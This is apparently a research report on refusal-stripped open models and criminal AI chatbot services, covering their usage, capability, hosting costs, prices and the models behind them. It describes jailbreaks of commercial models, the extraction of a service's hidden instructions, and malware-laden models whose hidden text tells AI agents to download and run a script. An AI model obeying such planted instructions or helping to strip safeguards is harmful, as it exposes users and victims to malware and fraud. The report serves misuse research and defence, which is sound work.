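Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of the models in their census. Of the 16,106 listings they collected, only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to a paid criminal chatbot. The search collected only listings that matched a model's name, so the count doesn't show how common such discussion is on the forums. The search would also have missed sellers who hide which model they use.

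Programs built on stripped models provide more evidence of what people want. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and classed 411 (25 per cent) as malicious. It classed the rest as "ambiguous" and none as harmless, although 16 per cent of the programs process documents. The malicious group includes tools for hacking and fraud, but also programs whose content depends on the absence of safeguards, a description that could cover sexual chatbots.

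In an earlier and smaller search, Lin and colleagues found 229 such programs and judged most to have benign purposes. They counted 14 (6 per cent) as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 6 and 25 per cent. Both figures are shares of programs, not users, and many of the programs may have hardly any users. The 1,643 programs averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where a star is like a "like" on social media.

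Some people use stripped models through websites instead of downloading them. Lin and colleagues identified 52 such services, of which 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code (some offered both). Most also let customers choose ordinary or closed models, so their customers are not necessarily using stripped ones. The role-play service with the abusive scenarios had more than 14,000 active users, but the researchers found only 183 accounts that reported paying for it, a figure they treat as a minimum.

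Ordinary AI businesses also sell access to uncensored models. One company that 10a Labs studied offers 144 models, including uncensored models and well-known closed ones. It commissioned a stripped model from an established maker of such models and reports that the model refuses 2.2 per cent of requests. Its basic uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens (pieces of words), a price that would hardly deter a fraudster. Developers have built the commissioned model or the company's service into 77 GitHub projects, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot. Commercial hosting still looked rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for AI services.

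### Easy installation and the growth of applications

Growth in new applications sped up in mid-2025, months before the new tool multiplied the supply of stripped models, which suggests that a shortage of those models had not been holding developers back. People published about 30 new applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that fetches a model from its own library and runs it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 per cent of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 per cent. One family of stripped models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library offers it by default. Amazon and DigitalOcean have made installation easier still by offering one-click setup of Ollama on rented machines, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026)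 describes.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on timing. 10a Labs did not count applications built on ordinary models over the same months, and those may have multiplied just as quickly because AI coding tools were making all hobby software easier to write. GitHub developers may also behave differently from fraudsters. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a rising number of stripped models as a sign that more criminals are using them. Another 2,000 models would not help an offender who could not install any of the first 2,000, though a simpler installer might help a lot.

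### Booby-trapped models

People who download stripped models can be exposed to malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five that contained malware. All five had names that advertised them as uncensored or abliterated.

Two of the models contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Loading the model did not start the program, which sat in a part of the file that the software for running models ignores. The uploader then changed the chat template, a short script that prepares each message for the model, so that the model would open its replies with a command that started the program if the user ran it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program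 could steal saved passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. The other three models carried hidden instructions telling any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script.

The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that the number of people affected could be lower. The uploader of the two Windows models added the command that starts the malicious program only on 26 November, the day before that count, so earlier downloads contain the program but not the command. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one in Ollama's library, with 173 downloads.

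Five models out of more than three million is very few, though a scan can miss attacks it wasn't designed to detect. The models' names suggest that the attackers saw people looking for uncensored models as promising targets. Those people include would-be criminals, who might have their own passwords stolen. This risk is a disadvantage of free stripped models compared with jailbroken chatbots, which don't require a download from a stranger.

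## How capable refusal-stripped models are and what it takes to run them

A clean copy of a stripped model will usually answer a harmful request, but the answer may be wrong or useless. An offender's success rate depends on the quality of the answers, yet studies often count only how many requests the model answers, because it is much easier to check a reply for a refusal than to find out whether its malware would run or its scam letter would fool anyone.

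In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) describe an edit as "surface removal only" if refusals fall but success at the task stays the same. This result shows that the model refuses less, but it is not evidence that the model is more useful.

One study tested several edits on Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, using 30 legitimate security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code. The unmodified models refused 17 per cent of the tasks and scored 0.46 out of 1 on average. Erasing a single refusal direction raised the score only slightly, to 0.50, and erasing a random direction raised it to 0.47. Erasing the refusal direction had a much larger effect on compliance with a separate set of harmful requests, which rose from 10 to 47 per cent.

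Stripping had little room to help here, since the original models already attempted about five tasks in six.

Training the models on 240 examples of security work raised the average score to 0.87, a far larger gain than stripping produced. But that score measures how closely an answer matches a marking scheme. When Isaac and Gervais ran the models' code for four repair tasks, the trained version passed two and the original passed one.

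### How much ability survives stripping

Larger models keep most of their general ability after their refusals are stripped. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) used several methods to strip five pairs of open models, each an older release and a newer one. Across the 42 stripped models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points. A loss of four points would probably make little difference to most offenders.

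The choice of method matters more than these averages suggest. Young's earlier comparison, from December 2025, covered models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that some tools reduced ability much more than others. In the newer study, an edit adjusted to suit the design of Google's Gemma-4-31B removed more refusals than the standard version but lowered the model's score on a programming test by 53 points. Somebody who downloads a badly stripped model may get one that agrees to everything but can no longer write working code.

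Young found that newer safety training was not consistently harder to remove. The table gives the share of 972 harmful requests that each model refused, according to an automatic judge, before stripping and after whichever of Young's main methods worked best on it.

| Older and newer model | Older, before | Older, after | Newer, before | Newer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
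| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically moved by about nine percentage points. The higher refusal rates don't offer much protection either, because hobbyists sometimes achieve lower ones. A public stripped version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 per cent of the requests and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 per cent, with almost no loss of general ability.

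General tests don't measure how good a model is at crime, and Young ran these with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may understate what the newer models can do. Young cites a study that comes closer to measuring criminal ability, which tested refusal-stripped programming models with requests to plant security flaws in code. The models complied, but their success rate depended on their size.

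Jailbreaking can reduce a model's ability more than stripping out its refusals does. Young cites another experiment in which models trained to refuse harmless topics lost up to 92 per cent of their accuracy on those topics when researchers jailbroke them. That is a worst case, but it means a jailbroken closed model may lose some of its lead over a stripped open one.

Some of the strongest open models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers had similar results with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards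 didn't block the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or offensive operations. For such tasks, an offender gains from the open release itself, and removing refusals adds almost nothing.

### Training a model for harm

An attacker with money and expertise could go beyond stripping out refusals and train a model to be better at causing harm. In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, rewarding them for success at tasks in each field. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released in April. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models could do.

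This was a stronger test than stripping refusals alone, because few offenders could match OpenAI's skill at training models. But it compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, and ordinary open models have since become much more capable.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, in overall ability, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits by itself. They also got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques.

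Fasano and colleagues published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for stronger safeguards, but other work supports their view of the model's ability. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks need only one click from the victim.

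OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. Anyone repeating the study would start with a far stronger model, which might have the most worrying abilities even before any harmful training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training text, stripping the model's refusals exposes less of it. Erasing knowledge of such material from a finished model is less reliable, because attackers can often recover it.

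Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the model people can download is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

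The small effect is unsurprising, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skills as finding an ordinary bug. A user might also restore some of the missing material by fine-tuning the model on it or giving the model documents to read.

Filtering training data may also affect how well refusals survive stripping. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared versions of one model with 1.7 billion parameters. A version trained only on text rated safe still lost refusals when the researchers stripped it. The most resistant version combined filtering with cautionary rewrites of unsafe text, labels marking harmful material and examples of refusals, and it still refused most of the 50 harmful requests after stripping. The study counted refusals, so it doesn't show how much the stripped versions knew, and the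 result may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

Other researchers have tried to make open models resistant to tampering, but Young cites a test in which attackers defeated such defences 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for an undefended model. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) instead trains a model to give plausible but wrong answers if someone strips its refusals. After stripping, between 51 and 90 per cent of its answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw. Attackers can recover some correct answers by asking many times and combining the responses. The defence is also poorly suited to fraud, because a scammer can read a letter and judge whether it is usable.

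### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates put closed models between two months and a year ahead of open ones. If the lead were years, a jailbroken closed model would nearly always be the better tool for a difficult crime. The estimates are generally made by taking an open model's score on a set of tests, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two. They differ because they use different tests and dates.

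The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap in general ability between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on models released up to October 2025. The range comes from two outside measures. The lower figure is from an index that combines tests of maths, programming, reasoning and languages. The higher figure, which AISI treats as an upper bound, is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI suggests the figures may differ because developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known tests, or because their models struggle more with long tasks.

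Some evidence supports the first explanation. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how it handles an unfamiliar task.

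More recent estimates of the lag in general ability are at the low end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another general index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

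The lag therefore grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Studies that report the lag only at an open model's release understate how far behind offenders usually are. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not yet released, which offenders cannot use anyway.

The lag on hacking seems somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate a lag of 5 to 13 months for hacking tasks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают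 обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The newspaper does not explain how they measured it, so it is unclear whether the wider range reflects harder tasks, older models or something else.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, a closed model with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(6/8)). In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

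The lag between closed and open models hardly matters for crimes that any recent model can help with, such as writing scam messages. For difficult intrusions, it is roughly how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability from people who cannot get past them. Defenders can use that time to fix some flaws. Once an open model catches up, somebody soon strips it. Russinovich reports that stripped versions of almost every popular model appear within days.

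### Memory and rent

The best open models are far too large for a home computer. The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Russinovich.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
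| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 753 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Actual file sizes are close to these figures. Young's copy of Qwen2.5-32B took up 65.5 gigabytes at 16 bits. Running a model also takes some memory for the conversation, and an agent (a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks) needs more if it has to keep track of long documents or a lot of code.

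A common type of data-centre graphics card has 80 gigabytes of memory. One card can run an 8-billion-parameter model at full 16-bit precision with plenty of memory to spare. GLM-5.2 needs at least five cards at 4 bits, ten at 8 bits and 19 at 16 bits, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Many providers rent these cards in servers of eight, so one server can run the 4-bit version.

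Rents vary with the provider, the contract and the demand for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a card costs $3 an hour. Running the small model continuously for a month would then cost $2,160, though hardly anyone would rent such a card for it because the model fits on a laptop. The eight-card server would cost $24 an hour, or $17,280 a month. In the invented fraud example, where each victim lost $1,000, an offender who kept every dollar would need 18 extra victims a month to cover the server's rent.

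Few offenders would need a server all month, and renting one for a ten-hour job would cost $240 at the same hourly rate. Lee's figure of roughly $1,000 for each Firefox attack is a better guide to the cost of difficult work, because it comes from an actual run. An established ransomware group could easily afford that, but it would be a real expense for a teenager experimenting at home.

Users can also run large models on their own hardware. A desktop with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory can hold the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 and run it slowly. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation, but the computer still has to store all of them. Desktops with this much memory are expensive and unusual, and slow answers are a particular problem for an agent that may have to call the model hundreds of times.

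### Which offenders can run which models

Anyone with an ordinary laptop can run a compressed 8-billion-parameter model, and most stripped models in circulation are about that size or moderately larger. Models of this size can draft and translate messages and play a character in a simple chat. AISI found that small open models trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger and more expensive ones at changing people's minds about politics. Romance fraud involves a different kind of persuasion, and stripped models have not had that training, but the result is a reason to doubt that fraudsters need the biggest models.

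A gaming computer whose graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory can run a 32-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. That is enough for the larger models in Young's study, which kept nearly all their general ability after careful stripping. Young tested them at 16 bits, so the results don't include any further loss from compression. An offender with some technical skill could privately use one of these models for programming help and to automate routine work, but it would be much less capable than GLM-5.3 at a difficult intrusion.

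Organised groups and skilled individuals can run the largest open models if they can rent a server, set up the software and pay without exposing themselves. Renting takes away some of the privacy that makes a stripped model attractive, because the provider has a customer account and payment details even if it never looks at the server's activity. These users may also need the model least, since they can hire specialists.

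Novices have the most to gain from a model that could carry out a whole attack, but the models they can run at home are the least capable of doing so. They can use a more capable model only if someone else runs it for them. One rented server can handle requests from many people at once, so if 100 customers shared the $17,280 monthly rent, each would pay about $173.

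## What malicious AI services run on, cost and sell

Since 2023, sellers have offered criminals chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing, usually for a monthly fee. Such a service could let novices use a large refusal-stripped model that they could not run at home. But most of the services that researchers have managed to inspect ran an ordinary model, often a closed one, with a jailbreak added, which was cheaper to set up.

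### The first systematic study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious AI applications from 2023. Only 14 were paid services, found on underground markets and forums, where 25 of the 13,353 listings the researchers collected advertised such services. The other 198 were free chatbots on two public platforms where anyone can make a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model.

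The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, buying seven and receiving two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose sellers promised to email access automatically, but received nothing.

Sellers do not reliably name the model behind a service, so the researchers had to identify it themselves. Two services came as source code, which named the model. For services on websites, the researchers inspected the traffic between their browser and the server, which in one case contained a model's name. The public platforms displayed the model behind each free chatbot.

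The models behind three paid services remained uncertain. To identify them, the researchers collected 15,114 replies from six candidate models and trained a classifier to identify which model had written a reply. In tests its precision and recall were both 0.87, so it was right about seven times in eight. It could only output one of those six models, so it would have mislabelled a service that ran on anything else. But its results for all three services matched clues from the traffic or from the sellers.

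The researchers identified eight underlying models. Six were closed, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other two models were open-weight. Two free chatbots used Pygmalion-13B, which its makers had tuned for role-play, and one paid service, FreedomGPT, used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. In total, three of the 205 applications whose model the researchers identified used open-weight models.

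Lin and colleagues describe four of the eight models as uncensored, but two of those were Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older closed models from OpenAI that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. The makers of the free chatbots could only use models that the platforms offered, so their choices are weak evidence of what a seller with their own server would pick.

### How well the early services worked

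The researchers gave each of the nine services 31 requests taken from sellers' adverts, three times each. FreedomGPT, the only one running on a stripped open model, complied with malware requests more often than EscapeGPT, a jailbroken GPT-3.5, but was less useful. It produced code in 90 per cent of its answers, compared with 78 per cent for EscapeGPT, and 21 per cent of its answers compiled (passed the basic checks a program must pass before it can run), compared with 67 per cent.

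Jailbreaking did not guarantee good results either. XXXGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, and only 5 per cent of its answers compiled. Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and 22 per cent of its answers compiled, compared with 57 per cent for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

Code that compiles may still do nothing harmful. The services wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two known security flaws. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked against the vulnerable software. Some only printed a description of the flaw. Seven of the services' attack programs did succeed on a training system full of easy targets, which suggests that the services could reproduce general types of attack but not adapt them to a particular flaw.

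The phishing test came closer to measuring marginal uplift, because it compared the services' output with what criminals already had. The researchers showed 83 people a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails from the services and phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails and 69 per cent of the older ones. The figures for fake websites were 73 and 58 per cent. The services' phishing was therefore slightly less convincing by this measure. However, the researchers hid sender addresses and web links, so the test covered only wording and design.

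Some of these results are out of date. The 2023 models failed to exploit two published flaws, but in 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. A service built on a current model would probably do much better in the same tests.

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe the market at the end of 2025. They found that new brands no longer appeared every week and that a handful of established sellers had lasted. Most still sold jailbroken commercial models. They found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure, and they think this makes economic sense because a seller can exploit research that legitimate companies have already paid for.

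A service that relies on those companies can stop working when they retire a model. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked, and three of the other five had stopped when OpenAI retired the Davinci models that January. FreedomGPT was among the four that still worked, and no developer can retire a model that a seller has already downloaded.

### What later services turned out to be

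The original WormGPT, which drew wide press coverage in mid-2023, ran on GPT-J, according to its sellers. GPT-J is an open base model with 6 billion parameters that was released in 2021 and had no trained refusals to strip.

The sellers closed the service within months, blaming the press, and other people took over the name. CyberScoop reports that a researcher at the security company Cato Networks extracted the hidden instructions from one later WormGPT. These identified the model as Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's AI company, and told it to bypass its safeguards. Cato traced another WormGPT to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) concludes that the modern versions share no code with the original.

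Xanthorox's seller claims to run an uncensored model on local machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho tested the service and concluded that it almost certainly passes requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's Gemini, rather than running locally. Google also says Xanthorox relies on jailbroken commercial services. The seller's claim that the product is for ethical hacking and research, reported in Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, is just as doubtful.

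The best evidence about any single service comes from leaked source code, which Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied. Kommersant reports that the service, advertised as a specialised hacking AI, contained an ordinary open model from Mistral with instructions to act like an AI without restrictions. The model was probably Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, because CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists it among its keywords. The service retold publicly available articles about cybersecurity. It lacked the automatic network scanning promised in its adverts, and it could not produce the advertised viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection.

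This service ran on an open-weight model, apparently without stripping its refusals. Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that experts think buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models. The model may well have refused customers' requests when the instructions failed to override its training. Anyone who could use a search engine would have gained very little from the service.

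Kriminal offers access to a much stronger model, Grok. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal is a jailbreak on other companies' services, though its operators advertise it as more than that. The code that the website sends to every visitor's browser lists these companies and links to the pages where the operators top up their accounts. Grok handles all the main conversations, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, both open-weight models, do some specialised work. Kriminal rents those two through an intermediary instead of running its own copies. The site also offers Anthropic's Claude, but the code doesn't show how the operators obtain it.

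ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was. The reply was Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. Such replies are poor evidence because models often misidentify themselves and operators can script the answer. The supplier list is much stronger evidence because the operators wrote it for their own use.

Luciferus is the most likely recent example of a service built on a refusal-stripped open model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an advert for the service in August. The seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is probably a version of Alibaba's Qwen. When Sophos asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, the service supplied code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test does not show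 whether it works.

DIG AI is harder to classify. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), written by the security company Resecurity, reports the service's author as saying that it runs on "ChatGPT Turbo". OpenAI's Turbo models write text, but Resecurity also found that DIG AI could help produce sexual images of children, so it probably uses at least one other model. Some requests took three to five minutes, which Resecurity attributes to limited computing power. The model could be running on the author's own hardware, but an overloaded website could be just as slow.

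Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers three more services without establishing what any of them runs on:

- **APEX AI** supposedly runs on the buyer's own machine and plans a complete attack from the name of a target. A possibly related seller offers a hosted version and describes it, with some candour, as "regular artificial intelligence". This seller also published a program that exploits a flaw in the WinRAR file-compression software, supposedly written by the AI. The flaw had been public knowledge since 2025, and the seller withheld the source code.
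- **MessiahGPT**'s operator claims to have trained a model from scratch on dark-web archives and leaked documents. Trellix states flatly that it is not a jailbreak of a commercial model, then says that outsiders cannot verify the operator's technical claims.
- **DarkGPT**, which shares its name with a service from 2023, could be either a stripped local model or a jailbroken public one, according to Trellix.

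The table compares sellers' claims with what outsiders have established.

| Service | Seller's claim | Model behind it | Who established this, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Probably GPT-J | Nobody independent; the sellers said so |
| FreedomGPT, 2023 | An uncensored model called Liberty | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a stripped open model | Lin and colleagues, from a download link and their classifier |
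| EscapeGPT, 2023 | A jailbroken GPT | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | Lin and colleagues, from network traffic and their classifier |
| Later WormGPTs | Uncensored AI | Grok in one case, Mixtral in another | Cato Networks, which extracted hidden instructions from the Grok version |
| Xanthorox | An uncensored model on local machines | One or more commercial models, probably including Gemini | Ciancaglini and Sancho, from tests; Google broadly agrees |
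| Leaked service, 2026 | A specialised hacking AI | An ordinary open Mistral model | Positive Technologies and ITMO, from source code |
| Kriminal | Its own model | Mainly Grok | ThreatDown, from the website's code |
| Luciferus | Its own model, 120 billion parameters | Possibly Qwen | Sophos, with low confidence |
| DIG AI | "ChatGPT Turbo" | Unknown | Nobody |
| APEX AI | A self-hosted uncensored tool | Unknown | Nobody |
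| MessiahGPT | A model trained from scratch | Unknown | Nobody |
| DarkGPT, 2026 | An advanced model without restrictions | Unknown | Nobody |

FreedomGPT is the only service here that clearly ran on a refusal-stripped open model, and Luciferus may be another. The true number could be considerably higher, because sellers who run stripped models privately are probably over-represented among the services whose models are unknown. These sellers have no supplier to reveal, whereas resellers leave traces such as supplier names, billing links and hidden instructions.

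Sellers also have more reason to use open models than they did in 2025, when Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the tuned Gemini they believed was behind Xanthorox. Open models have since improved greatly, and using one avoids the risk of losing a supplier. Ciancaglini and Sancho similarly note that an AI company can disable malware that sends requests to its model by cancelling the malware's access key. ThreatDown is less optimistic about stopping Kriminal, because each of its suppliers sees only part of the operation. But Kriminal's operators depend on Grok for every main conversation, so losing that account would at least force them to open another or find a substitute.

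### Prices, customers and revenue

Most services cost about as much as a legitimate AI subscription, though a few cost far more. Services sold under the WormGPT name have the longest record of prices. The original cost €109 a month in 2023. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) gives a price of €60 a month for the later versions that Cato studied. *Hacking as a Prompt* gives $50 a month for WormGPT 4 and also describes KawaiiGPT, a free alternative. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, it passes requests to commercial models, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.

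| Service | Price | Free use |
|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT, 2023 | $199 a month | None |
| Evil-GPT, 2023 | $10 | None |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | $300 a month | – |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month | – |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Unlimited by price |
| Kriminal, 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | A limited plan |
| MessiahGPT, 2026 | From $8 a month | 50 requests |
| APEX AI, hosted version, 2026 | $100 a month | – |
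| Luciferus, 2026 | $35 to $75 a month in the advert; $22 to $47.14 on its website | – |

Far less is known about how many people pay. In the leaked service, about 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had bought access, or roughly 5 per cent. Kommersant puts the price of such services at $60 to $700. If each of the 200 paid once at a price in that range, the service took in:

> lowest: 200 × $60 = $12,000
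>
> highest: 200 × $700 = $140,000

This estimate assumes that the leaked service charged prices typical of its competitors, that nobody renewed and that nobody got a refund. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range, since $140,000 would require every customer to have chosen the most expensive option, though renewals would raise the total. CNews reports prices of $20 to $50 a month for ordinary subscriptions, at which 200 customers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month while they all stayed.

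The only direct measurement of revenue falls within the first range. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the original WormGPT and counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. They checked that the amounts fitted the service's prices. The average Bitcoin payment was $992 and the average Ethereum payment only $27, so the total cannot be converted into a number of monthly subscribers. The total also doesn't measure use, because the researchers received nothing for their own payment and other buyers complained of the same thing.

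Kriminal's home page advertises more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. At the standard rate of 10 cents a message, those 18,400 would be worth $1,840. The operators have good reason to exaggerate, but even these figures suggest that most people tried the service briefly and left.

Some customers are not criminals. Security companies and academics register for these services to study them, and journalists and curious teenagers probably register too. A registered user is therefore much weaker evidence of adoption than a paying one, and even a paying customer may never use the service to commit a crime.

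Small revenues limit what sellers can afford to run. At the illustrative rent of $3 an hour per graphics card, a seller with 200 customers would need $10.80 a month from each to cover a small Mistral model and $86.40 to cover GLM-5.2. Most services in the table charge less than $86.40, and even that price would leave no profit. A seller with a few hundred customers has a strong incentive to run a small model or pay a supplier by the message. Renting an open model by the message, as Kriminal's operators do for some tasks, avoids the fixed cost but makes the seller dependent on a supplier again.

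Operators may also be raising money from investors, or defrauding them. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a site using the WormGPT name whose operators claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, or about $20,000 each, though the researchers doubt the figure.

### What a price can and cannot show

A useful service can still sell at a low price if buyers have good alternatives. Suppose a chatbot would earn a fraudster an extra $500 a month. With no alternative, he might pay almost that much for it. If a free stripped model would earn him an extra $490 a month, he should pay no more than $10 a month for the chatbot, even though AI is still worth $500 a month to him. Price is therefore better evidence of marginal uplift than of uplift over no AI, and it reflects only what buyers expect before they have used the product.

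Criminals have many alternatives. They can use home-made substitutes, which Lin and colleagues found in their census of uncensored models, or buy stolen accounts with legitimate AI companies. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents. Trellix found a trader buying stolen access to Claude subscriptions for 50 cents to $35, depending on the plan and its remaining allowance. Rapid7 concludes that free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

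A stolen account doesn't remove the model's refusals, but criminals can still use it for work that looks innocent. This competition keeps down the prices of malicious AI services that offer much the same capabilities.

Fraud among sellers also affects prices. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and three never arrived. A buyer who expected to lose his money 30 per cent of the time would pay at most $70 for access that was worth $100 to him. Honest sellers then earn less than their product is worth, and some may leave the market, which raises the share of cheats. Prices can therefore fall because buyers trust sellers less, even if the models are as capable as before.

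High prices are no more reliable a guide to quality. The leaked service's sellers charged for features that did not exist. Luciferus lists different prices in its advert and on its website, and Sophos could not explain the difference. A novice who cannot judge malware may take a high price as a sign of quality, but Lin and colleagues found no clear relation between price and quality.

Changes in price over time could be more informative. Hughes and colleagues proposed tracking prices for fake sexual images, and the same method could work for chatbots. It would track the premium for having no refusals, which is the price of unrestricted access to a model minus the ordinary price of a similar model. The premium should fall towards zero if anyone could remove the restrictions for free. If developers made jailbreaks much harder and no stripped model could do the same work, it should rise because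 buyers should be willing to pay more.

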